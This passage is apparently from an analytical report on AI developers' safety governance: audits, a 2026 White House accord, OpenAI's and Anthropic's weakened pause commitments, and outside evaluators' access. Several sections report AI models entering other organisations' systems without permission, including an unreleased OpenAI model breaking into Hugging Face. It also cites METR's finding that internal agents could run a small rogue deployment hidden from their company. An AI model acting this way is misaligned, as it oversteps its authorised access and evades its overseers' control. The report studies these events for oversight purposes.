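Early drafts would be the best evidence on all three companies. If a company's draft already had thresholds and a promise to pause before the company spoke to METR, the advice added little. Without drafts, researchers could look for details that only METR had proposed and compare companies that consulted it with companies that didn't. They could also ask METR which of its suggestions each company refused, since a company that accepted only the ones that were easy to adopt was probably following its own interests.

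### What experts already agreed on

Companies might also have acted anyway, since many of their own staff wanted them to. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023), in *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, invited 92 experts to judge 50 statements about what developers should do. In April and May 2023, 51 replied, including 25 who worked at developers. On average, 85.2% agreed with each practice. For several practices, including risk assessments before a release and outside audits of models, 98% agreed.

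The table gives the average score for some of the practices, on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

| What a developer should do | Average score |
|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | 1.9 |
| Have outsiders audit its models | 1.8 |
| Pause development if it detects dangerous capabilities | 1.6 |
| Set up a risk committee of the board | 1.4 |
| Appoint a chief risk officer | 1.4 |
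| Set up an internal audit team | 1.3 |
| Take part in scrutiny between rival developers | 0.7 |
| Tell other developers before it releases a powerful model | 0.4 |

People at developers agreed with the statements more (1.54 on average) than people at nonprofits and think tanks (1.36) or academics (1.16). So several months before Anthropic published its policy, the tests central to it had strong support among the developers' staff who replied. The two ideas that involve dealing with rivals were among the statements with the least agreement, which is discouraging for advisers who work on coordination.

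This is limited evidence, partly because it is easy to agree with a one-line statement that doesn't mention the cost. Schuett and colleagues suspected that their abstract wording had raised the scores. They chose experts they considered leading, which probably favoured people they knew, and those who cared most may have been more likely to reply. Staff at developers were also less supportive of pausing, which is expensive, than other respondents (1.4 against 1.9), though with so few people the difference could be chance. Most employees also don't decide when their company pauses.

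The survey suggests that advisers rarely need to convince a developer's safety staff that testing is a good idea. They may be more useful in working out the details and taking the idea to someone who can approve it.

### Three lines of defence and an internal auditor

Schuett had been working on one such set of details. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, adapted a model that became popular with banks after the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. In an AI company it would work like this:

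1. The managers who lead research and products are responsible for the risks their work creates.
2. Risk, legal and compliance staff help those managers and challenge them.
3. Internal auditors check whether all of this works and report to the board of directors.

The auditors' independence from the executives matters most, because outside directors work part-time and know mostly what executives choose to tell them. Schuett (2024), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains that a chief risk officer tells the board how large the risks are, while the head of internal audit tells it how far to trust that report. The auditor might discover, for instance, that the company never tested a model for an important capability.

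An internal auditor could also check whether a company is following its own frontier safety policy. A pause would be extremely expensive, so everyone involved has a reason to conclude that the safeguards are good enough. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents. Schuett also suggests them as a contact for whistleblowers, because they don't answer to the manager an employee wants to report.

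Large technology companies such as Microsoft and Google's parent, Alphabet, had internal auditors when Schuett wrote, but these auditors often neglected the risks AI poses to society. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not seem to have an internal audit function, judging from public information. Schuett wanted them to set one up and thought regulators would eventually need to consider requiring it, since companies shouldn't "grade their own homework".

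How much good this would do is uncertain. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines of defence model reduces risk, even though 75% of the internal auditors in a 2015 survey covering 166 countries said their organisations used it. The evidence for internal audit by itself is stronger, and includes studies that link it to better fraud prevention. But preventing fraud is a more familiar problem than deciding whether a test can detect a deceptive AI model.

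Critics of the model say that the risk staff may lack the expertise to challenge the people they check, and may see only what those people show them. They also say that "when there are several people in charge—no one really is". Executives can find informal ways to influence their auditors, and few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Schuett concedes most of these points but thinks good people and good design can reduce the problems. He presents internal audit as an obvious first step that may not be enough, which seems about right.

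### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. They were Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Anthropic's Amodei, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, xAI's founder Elon Musk, and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia. According to the news agency IANS, they committed their companies to four layers of control. The table compares these layers with Schuett's proposals.

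| Job | Schuett's proposals | The accord |
|---|---|---|
| Keep risks low from day to day | Research and product managers | Internal controls on models' capabilities and alignment, during training and deployment |
| Check and challenge that work | Risk, legal and compliance staff | An internal team that makes sure the controls work and problems get fixed |
| Tell the board whether to trust the executives | Internal auditors who are independent of the executives | The internal team reports to the board committee |
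| Provide an outside view | Outside auditors, in addition to internal ones | An independent outside auditor or evaluator |
| Oversee the whole system | Audit and risk committees of the board | An independent committee of the board |

The two designs are similar, but the accord has one internal checking team and Schuett's has two. Infosecurity Magazine and IANS describe the outside auditor and the board committee as independent, but not the internal team. A company could therefore assign internal checking to a team whose head reports to the chief executive every day and to the directors a few times a year. Schuett wanted to prevent this because such a team has reason to go easy on the executive who decides its pay.

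The outside auditor might compensate for this weakness, but the accord doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, and it contains no penalties or means of enforcement (NDTV Profit, 2026). A company could hire a lenient auditor, or ignore a strict one, without breaking any law. (Amodei's embedded evaluators would be a more demanding version of this outside check.) The companies did agree to meet regularly to set standards, and the accord leaves open the possibility of turning its promises into law.

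### Whether advice shaped the accord

The resemblance is weak evidence that Schuett or anyone like him influenced the accord. He took his model from banking, and a company lawyer or government official with experience of finance could have done the same without reading anything about AI. Three of the accord's four layers would be familiar to the audit committee of almost any large company. The accord also has no detail that can be traced to a particular source, whereas Anthropic's policy included ARC Evals' test for self-copying models.

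The timing also points to other causes. Schuett made his first proposal in December 2022, almost four years before the six companies jointly signed anything like it. In the months before they signed, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed tests in which models had reached beyond the test environment. These incidents very likely influenced the signatories' promise to make sure that their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways.

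The companies and the president also had their own reasons to sign. Trump was calling for "tremendous self-regulation", and he could point to a voluntary accord when people demanded new laws. The accord burdened the companies much less than a law with penalties would have. Some of them had already done part of what they promised. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, had a committee that oversaw safety across the company, and both OpenAI and Anthropic had let METR test their models.

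Even so, the advice may have mattered, because a frightened government needs something to propose, and by 2026 it could draw on years of published work on auditing AI companies. This would fit Dafoe's view that research builds up assets that decision-makers use later. If so, the advice would help explain the terms the companies signed, even though the incidents explain the timing. But the same published work would have been available without any one adviser, so this is a better argument for having some people work on audits than for adding more.

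To show that advice made the difference, someone would need to find out who drafted the accord, what they had read and whom they had consulted. It would be strong evidence if an official's early draft had no outside auditor, the official then met with an advocate of audits, and a later draft included an auditor. A participant's account would also be strong evidence, ideally from someone with no stake in claiming the credit.

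What the companies do next could also show whether they take outside advice. Signing the accord proves little, since a company could meet much of it by renaming teams it already has. Appointing a head of internal audit for AI whom only the directors could dismiss would be stronger evidence. The accord doesn't ask for this, and executives have little reason to volunteer for it, so a company that did it without pressure from a regulator or a lawsuit would probably have been following outside advice.

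## Do adopted safeguards survive commercial pressure?

A safeguard helps only while the company keeps it. The calculation for a team of advisers used an invented 0.5 chance that an adopted change would last. OpenAI is the best test of that guess. It began as a nonprofit with unusually strong protection against the profit motive, but later needed billions of dollars from investors. For several years, its board included a funder who had joined specifically to make OpenAI safer.

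### What $30 million bought

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended granting OpenAI $30 million over three years. As part of the arrangement, Open Philanthropy's executive director, Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and oversaw safety and governance there with one other director. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected most of the benefit to come from this partnership rather than from how OpenAI spent the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and argue for research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), careful study of future policy problems and good basic research.

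Open Philanthropy's reasoning was an early version of the case for advising developers. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than any organisation that worked only on reducing risk. It was willing to pay a lot for a small chance of a very large effect. It also disclosed that Amodei and Christiano, then researchers at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. These ties probably helped Karnofsky get OpenAI to listen to him, but they can't have made it easier to judge OpenAI impartially.

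Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that OpenAI wanted something other than the money. If Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant made little difference to a company with such rich backers, he argued, then the benefit to OpenAI was the endorsement of a funder known for worrying about AI. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. OpenAI may have been able to raise the money elsewhere, in which case the grant did little to speed it up, but that doesn't answer the point about endorsement.

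It is hard to say what Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board achieved. Open Philanthropy planned to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to OpenAI's activities, and outsiders still can't point to a decision that clearly went differently because he was a director. Board discussions are confidential, so this is only weak evidence that he achieved nothing. By early 2018 he was one of just four directors, along with Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, according to OpenAI. That year OpenAI adopted a charter that committed it to safe development. But Amodei, then an employee, wrote most of the charter, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes*, so he may deserve more of the credit than Karnofsky. In 2019, with Karnofsky still on the board, OpenAI set up a for-profit subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft.

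The grant's largest effect may have come after Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, the year his wife co-founded Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had once worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that same year, and in 2023 she voted to dismiss Altman. If Karnofsky's time on the board helped bring her there, Open Philanthropy's money bought some of the influence behind that vote as well as about four years of advice.

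### Why the board's power failed

OpenAI's board had strong formal powers. The nonprofit controlled the profit-making subsidiary, and its directors had no duty to increase anyone's profits. Sam Altman had helped design this structure. When the board dismissed him in November 2023, nobody had the legal power to overrule it.

Altman was back in five days. Microsoft, other investors and OpenAI's staff all pressed for his return, and many of the staff held valuable shares in a company worth more than $80 billion. Microsoft had also offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, so employees could leave without much risk. The directors could choose a new chief executive but couldn't make employees stay, and if the staff had left, the nonprofit would have controlled an almost empty company.

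Altman's dismissal was an imperfect test of whether safeguards survive commercial pressure. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI's new board and concluded that it came from a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety. The new board had reason to welcome that conclusion, just as Toner and McCauley had reason to blame the profit motive. But employees would have had the same shares to protect if the old board had dismissed Altman for launching a dangerous model.

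Nine months earlier, Karnofsky had advised companies to choose investors and staff who would accept a costly decision, and to warn them that one might come. OpenAI's directors had the legal power to make such a decision, but investors and staff had not been prepared for it, and the directors gave the staff very little explanation. An adviser helping to design a board should probably spend as much time on what employees own and expect as on who can dismiss whom.

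### What the attorneys general saved

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed a reorganisation under which the nonprofit would have given up control. It dropped this plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, and completed a different reorganisation that October.

Under the agreed terms, the nonprofit kept its power over the company's board and releases. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also required the safety committee to belong to the nonprofit rather than the company, and asked for advance notice of significant governance changes. Within a year, the nonprofit had to have at least two directors who were not on the company's board, which partly answers the complaint that the directors were overseeing themselves. Christiano is one such director, since he observes the company's board but is not a member.

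OpenAI still gave up one important protection, its cap on investors' profits. Anything above the cap would have gone to the nonprofit. The reorganisation removed the cap, as investors wanted, and gave the nonprofit ordinary stock instead. The nonprofit kept its formal control because two public officials could have blocked the deal. Campaigners and legal experts may well have influenced those officials. If so, their advice lasted better once someone with legal power had adopted it.

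### OpenAI's rule about reckless rivals

OpenAI's frontier safety policy has also changed under pressure. Under the first version, the Preparedness Framework of December 2023, OpenAI (2023) rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk before and after adding safeguards. It could release a model only if the rating after safeguards was medium or lower.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced this rule with one that lets the company release a model with "High" capabilities once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The new rule is vaguer, but not obviously weaker, since the old rating also took safeguards into account. An internal advisory group judges whether the safeguards are good enough, and the company's leadership can reject its advice.

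The revision also added a provision about rivals. If another developer releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". It must first meet these conditions:

- OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
- The change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
- Its safeguards remain more protective than the rival's.

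OpenAI reasoned that a rival's reckless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. If anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's model, blocking the same help in ChatGPT prevents less harm. Critics saw this reasoning as an excuse to cut corners. Fortune (2025) reported that criticism of the updated framework focused partly on this line, and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, among the critics.

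Suppose we could score safeguards from 0 to 10, and OpenAI is at 8 when a rival releases a dangerous model at 3. OpenAI's rule would let it drop to 4 and still be more protective than the rival. If every careful developer had the same rule and used it fully, they would all end up just above the most reckless company. The rule therefore prevents an endless race to the bottom, but the worst developer could still set the standard for everyone. The condition about overall risk is weak because each company can say that its own model adds little to a danger that already exists.

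Even so, advisers had suggested something similar in the exit clause of METR's 2023 proposal. But METR wanted companies to tell the government that their work was no longer safe if they used the clause, while OpenAI's policy calls only for a public acknowledgement.

### The first model to reach the top threshold

The 2025 framework also required OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reached "Critical" capability, until the company had specified adequate safeguards. In August 2026 the company concluded that its Astra model might have reached this level in hacking.

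OpenAI paused two weeks of training and kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework*. It also introduced monitoring that adds about 20% to the computing cost (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A company that cared only about speed would not have accepted that increase.

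At the same time, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. In 2025 it had expected to do this before any model reached the Critical level, so the revision was late. On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model had crossed the threshold and described stronger safeguards for its release. The halt lasted weeks, and OpenAI itself decided when the new safeguards were good enough, as the old terms allowed. Whether OpenAI's next framework contains a rule that could halt it again is a better test than how long this halt lasted.

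Events at OpenAI give other reasons for doubt. An unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The monitoring wasn't running because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The Financial Times then reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks, which OpenAI denied. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, notes that in both accounts, separate senior staff handle biology and hacking. OpenAI says they report to the head of safety. OpenAI's 2023 framework had given this work to one dedicated team. Whether or not that team still exists, it may now be harder for one person to see all the risks at once.

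### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic gradually weakened its promise to pause, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for GovAI. In 2023, the company could relax its limits in response to a rival only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could do so if a rival was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the language that implied it would pause at all.

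The table compares the main terms at both companies.

| Subject | Old terms | New terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: release | Only models rated "medium" or below after safeguards | "High" models too, if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk |
| OpenAI: a reckless rival | No provision | May lower safeguards, but must stay "more protective" than the rival |
| Anthropic: pausing | "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards | Will "strive to advance" recommendations for the whole industry |
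| Anthropic: theft by governments | Stronger security required at higher capability levels | Stronger security recommended for the whole industry |
| Anthropic: AI that does AI research | A written safety case once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | A higher threshold, and no commitment to write such a case |

Anthropic's default used to be strong safeguards for future models, which it could weaken if rivals did less. The default is now weaker safeguards, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

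Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if it stopped while others continued, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do useful safety research. According to Semafor, one executive said that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic added that one company might not be able to achieve some of the protection it had imagined. The research institute RAND had concluded that the highest level of security against theft was not yet achievable by anyone and would probably require help from national security agencies.

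The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to deny that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could force the company to pause. An honest report that the risk is high could be more useful than a strict rule that tempts a company to deceive itself.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (thezvi), Mowshowitz described the change as permission to release potentially unsafe models as long as someone else did it first. He reported that some people now consider all such promises worthless. Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first but came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause. They still thought Anthropic could have promised more, such as a minimum level of spending on its safety goals. They also argued that if competition really is the obstacle, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

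The timing supports the critics. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models could replace an entry-level researcher. Two weeks later it dropped that threshold. It had also excluded more kinds of insider from its security standard in May 2025, the same month it first applied the standard. One innocent explanation is that people read a rule most carefully when it is about to affect them, and then find real faults in it. Anthropic had also volunteered to publish reports on the danger of sabotage by its models, which included some of what the missing safety case would have covered. But rivals can't rely on a promise that a company revises whenever it is about to become a burden.

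The safeguards already in use fared much better. Anthropic kept its protections against chemical and biological weapons and committed to keeping them whatever its rivals do. It also began publishing regular reports on the risks of its models, including some that it uses only internally. So an adviser might give a filter that engineers have already built and made affordable well over a 50% chance of lasting. A promise to stop a future training run could remove more risk, but the adviser might put its chance of lasting well below 50%.

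### The Trust and the stock market

Anthropic designed its Long-Term Benefit Trust to withstand the kind of pressure that defeated OpenAI's board. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose most of its directors. In April 2026 the Trust gained the power to request outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

Anthropic is well protected from a hostile investor. Since it listed in November 2026, outside shareholders have had almost no formal power to object to a costly precaution, because the founders can outvote them on general matters (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO*).

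The Trust has much less protection from Anthropic's founders. Mowshowitz, on thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust by voting. Employees have votes on special matters, roughly in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. OpenAI's staff, by contrast, had to threaten to leave before they could defeat the board. Because the Trust controls the board, Anthropic is also exempt from the usual requirement for an independent nominating committee. KSL reports that the company has used this exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on that committee.

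This arrangement might work well if the founders remain more cautious than the market. They have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, which should make the share price matter less to them. But each of them held more than 240 million shares in September 2026, and they must also keep the company ahead of its rivals. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust still looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety.

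Anthropic's prospectus for investors became public on October 26, 2026. In it, the company warned that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even when this hurt shareholders in the near term, according to NDTV Profit. Tech Trenches, a blog critical of the company, quotes a warning that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". The blog also notes that the prospectus disclosed a delay of more than a month in training Anthropic's next model. These admissions deserve more trust than a blog post by the chief executive because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble.

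However, a warning that a company may sacrifice profit doesn't oblige it to do so. The warning mostly makes it harder for investors to complain if the company does. Anthropic also warned about its mission: "We cannot assure you that we will achieve our Company Purpose", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026). It also told investors that capability and safety are "mutually reinforcing" at Anthropic, according to The Straits Times, which makes caution sound as if it requires almost no sacrifice. Mowshowitz concluded that the company was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make sacrifices for safety. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School said that investors were funding a race to more autonomous AI while the company admitted that capability could outpace safety.

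Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, in an $81 billion offering. They rose by about 7% on the morning the training delay made headlines, so investors don't seem to have punished the delay. But index funds also had to buy the stock that day, and a delay of several weeks is a small sacrifice. A harder test would be a long delay during a bad year, when a falling share price would also make employees poorer.

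### Scoring companies on their promises

OpenAI and Anthropic are only two companies, and both had founders who worried about AI from the start. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined the 16 companies that had signed eight voluntary commitments. Most of the companies signed in 2023. The commitments covered testing, information sharing, security and research on social risks, among other things.

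The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. A company got a point for each question if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the question asked. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places, all with at least 60%.

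Companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. The 16 companies averaged 17% on the three questions about it, and 11 of them earned no points. This kind of security is expensive and customers can't see it, so it is where we would expect a voluntary promise to fail.

However, the scores may be too low. A company that protected its weights but didn't disclose how would get zero, and there are good reasons to keep security measures private. Some signatories also hardly develop models. The scores may be too high in other ways, since companies control which documents they publish. The study also can't show whether the promises changed anything, because a company could earn points for work it would have done anyway. The White House had created no way to check whether companies kept their promises, and Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments be precise and require companies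 to report what they did.

### What chemical companies and nuclear operators did

Other industries have tried to police themselves for much longer. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and badly damaged the chemical industry's reputation. The industry's American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which required member companies to adopt principles and codes of practice on matters such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies.

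In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox used US government data on toxic emissions to compare members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme with other chemical companies, adjusting for size and type of business. Members improved no faster than companies that had never joined and, if anything, improved more slowly. Members may have differed from other companies in ways the data missed, so this doesn't prove that the programme slowed their improvement. But it gives little support to the hope that a shared promise will improve behaviour by itself.

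American nuclear operators did better. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public against all of them. Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), credits it with a large part in the industry's safety improvements during the 1980s, though the government was also tightening its rules.

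| | Responsible Care in the 1990s | INPO |
|---|---|---|
| Who checked | Each company assessed itself | Visiting teams, including experienced staff from other operators |
| Who could compare the results | The trade association | The chief executives of the other operators |
| Cost of doing badly | No explicit penalty | Embarrassment, higher insurance costs and the threat of government action |

INPO's inspectors could see for themselves whether a plant followed good practice. INPO graded the plants, and chief executives learned at private meetings how their own plants compared with the rest. An executive who might ignore a junior safety officer had to explain a bad grade to other chief executives, whose own plants were at risk.

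Embarrassment was not always enough to make a plant's owner act. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the government's safety regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and top executives left. INPO was much more persuasive once the regulator had closed the plant.

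AI developers would find INPO hard to copy. Most electric utilities had local monopolies and could usually pass the cost of safety on to their customers, so a careful operator didn't lose business to a careless one. Nuclear engineers also had a much better idea of what a safe plant looks like than AI researchers have of a safe frontier model. An adviser could still persuade developers to accept visiting inspectors and let rival chief executives see the grades. But Peach Bottom suggests that the worst-run company might ignore the inspectors until a government had the power to shut it down.

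## Can advisers and evaluators inside a company stay independent?

AI developers choose whether to admit outside inspectors, so an inspector needs the developer's permission and usually wants to be invited back. This gives the developer some influence over the inspector even if it doesn't pay them. METR is the best case to study because it has worked with most of the leading developers and has been unusually candid about how its need for access affected its judgement.

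METR has few financial reasons to please a developer. It is funded by donations, has never accepted funding from an AI company, and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers. It also isn't short of money. In August 2026, it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, according to METR's *Updates*. Developers do let METR use their models for free, on a scale it calls significant. But METR mostly needs access from developers, which donors can't provide.

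### A pilot at four developers

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It wanted to know whether the AI agents working inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published that May, describes the process:

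1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the unedited text of their reasoning.
2. Each company also shared non-public information about what the models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how fast progress was going.
3. METR wrote a private report for each company.
4. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
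5. METR wrote the public report, which no company had the right to approve.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but not a robust one. METR thought they could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept it running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. It expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months.

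The last step in the process was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit its reports for approval. But METR admitted that it had not designed the pilot to hold companies robustly to account. A company could leave unannounced at any point before it approved the release of its information, so the public would not have known if a fifth company had joined, read an alarming private report and left.

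Companies could also redact anything non-public about themselves, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR said its need for good working relationships had influenced these decisions, though it stood by its conclusions. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

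Avoiding comparisons may have been the most damaging of these concessions. INPO used comparisons to embarrass badly run nuclear operators, but a report that covers four developers without ranking them doesn't embarrass any particular one.

### Investigating OpenAI

METR's work at OpenAI that summer was more restricted. From July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to test the company's system for monitoring its own agents. Someone accompanied them on site, and the OpenAI devices they used never left the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers found several flaws and gave OpenAI a 61-page report. The public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from it, and the researchers were not free to disclose the redactions.

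METR and Redwood also investigated the attack on Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story, reports that they changed the emphasis and tone of their report, among other things, in response to OpenAI's comments. They said OpenAI's feedback and redactions removed nothing else important to their conclusions, and they praised the access they eventually got. But they also said they had worried about deterring developers from calling in outsiders after the next serious incident, and that this shaped how they wrote and edited the report.

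An evaluator can reasonably soften a report slightly to keep access to the company, since doing so might allow several more investigations later. But the same reasoning will apply to each later report, so an evaluator who always follows it may never use that access to report candidly.

### Who controls the report

In September 2026, evaluators published an open letter setting out minimum conditions for their work: independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. Earlier that month, Amodei had proposed embedding evaluators as part of his plan for pacing, and had said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI had said something similar.

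Two people familiar with the private negotiations, however, told Reuters that as late as October 5, both companies wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. They discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

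Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic said the account described some of its discussions inaccurately, and that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. However, it reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators while they learned how its models work. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text of reports.

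The fear of leaks is reasonable. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and uses codenames for unreleased models (METR, 2026). Even so, attackers stole one of its keys for using public models in 2026, though METR believes they saw nothing sensitive. But a fact about how a developer trains its models can be both a trade secret and important evidence of danger. If the company alone decides what counts as a secret, it can remove that evidence too.

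By October 8, Anthropic had reportedly become more open in its talks with some evaluators, perhaps because it now needed them. A company that has publicly promised independent evaluation has to find an evaluator the public will believe, and there are few of those. METR's bargaining position was probably stronger in October than in February.

### Six people at Anthropic

On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR employees had received company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with the METR employees as they would with a colleague working on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

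The evaluators can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture (their internal design). Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when there is a strong enough reason. METR keeps the six evaluators separate from the rest of its staff. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

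METR may publish its findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. Anthropic can't veto them, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks a redaction goes too far, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reported that METR promised to describe the limits of its access in its report.

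Other evaluators get less. The table shows the three tiers that Anthropic is developing, as described by CNA.

| Tier | Access | Right to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Enough for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluator can challenge publicly | None named |
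| Third | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier | METR |

SecureBio is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report that deals with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and more freedom to publish after this review. A trial period is reasonable for a new evaluator, who might misunderstand or mishandle the data. But it also means Anthropic decides whether to expand SecureBio's access and freedom after reading SecureBio's review. An outside body could make that decision instead.

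### What Anthropic took out

A separate METR project shows how much the redaction rules matter. From mid-August to late October, METR studied internal data and interviewed employees to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In November it reported that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. But the agreement let Anthropic redact any non-public information, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR was free to disclose that this evidence had been removed, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

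*Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a post in which Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster, which would increase the danger METR was worried about. He has a point, but a company could say the same about almost any fact about how it builds its models, so somebody other than the company ought to test the claim.

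It is hard to say whether Anthropic would have preferred METR to reach a different conclusion. The finding was awkward for a company whose chief executive was calling for a slower pace, but Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, and investors tend to like rapid progress.

McCandlish said this study was separate from the embedded evaluators' work, so it doesn't show that the October terms failed. Those terms should allow fewer redactions. A better test would be a report by the embedded evaluators on something equally sensitive.

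### What OpenAI promised and what it delivered

On September 12, Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give outside evaluators "employee-like access". On November 16, the company announced agreements with four organisations. Their terms, many of which appear on thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, fall well short of that:

- **Apollo Research** has six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will assess whether models could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice.
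- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training by trial and error. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. A second METR project still lacks an agreed scope.
- **Transluce** has six weeks to examine the quality of some of OpenAI's own tests. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two intend to follow this with a longer assessment in early 2027.
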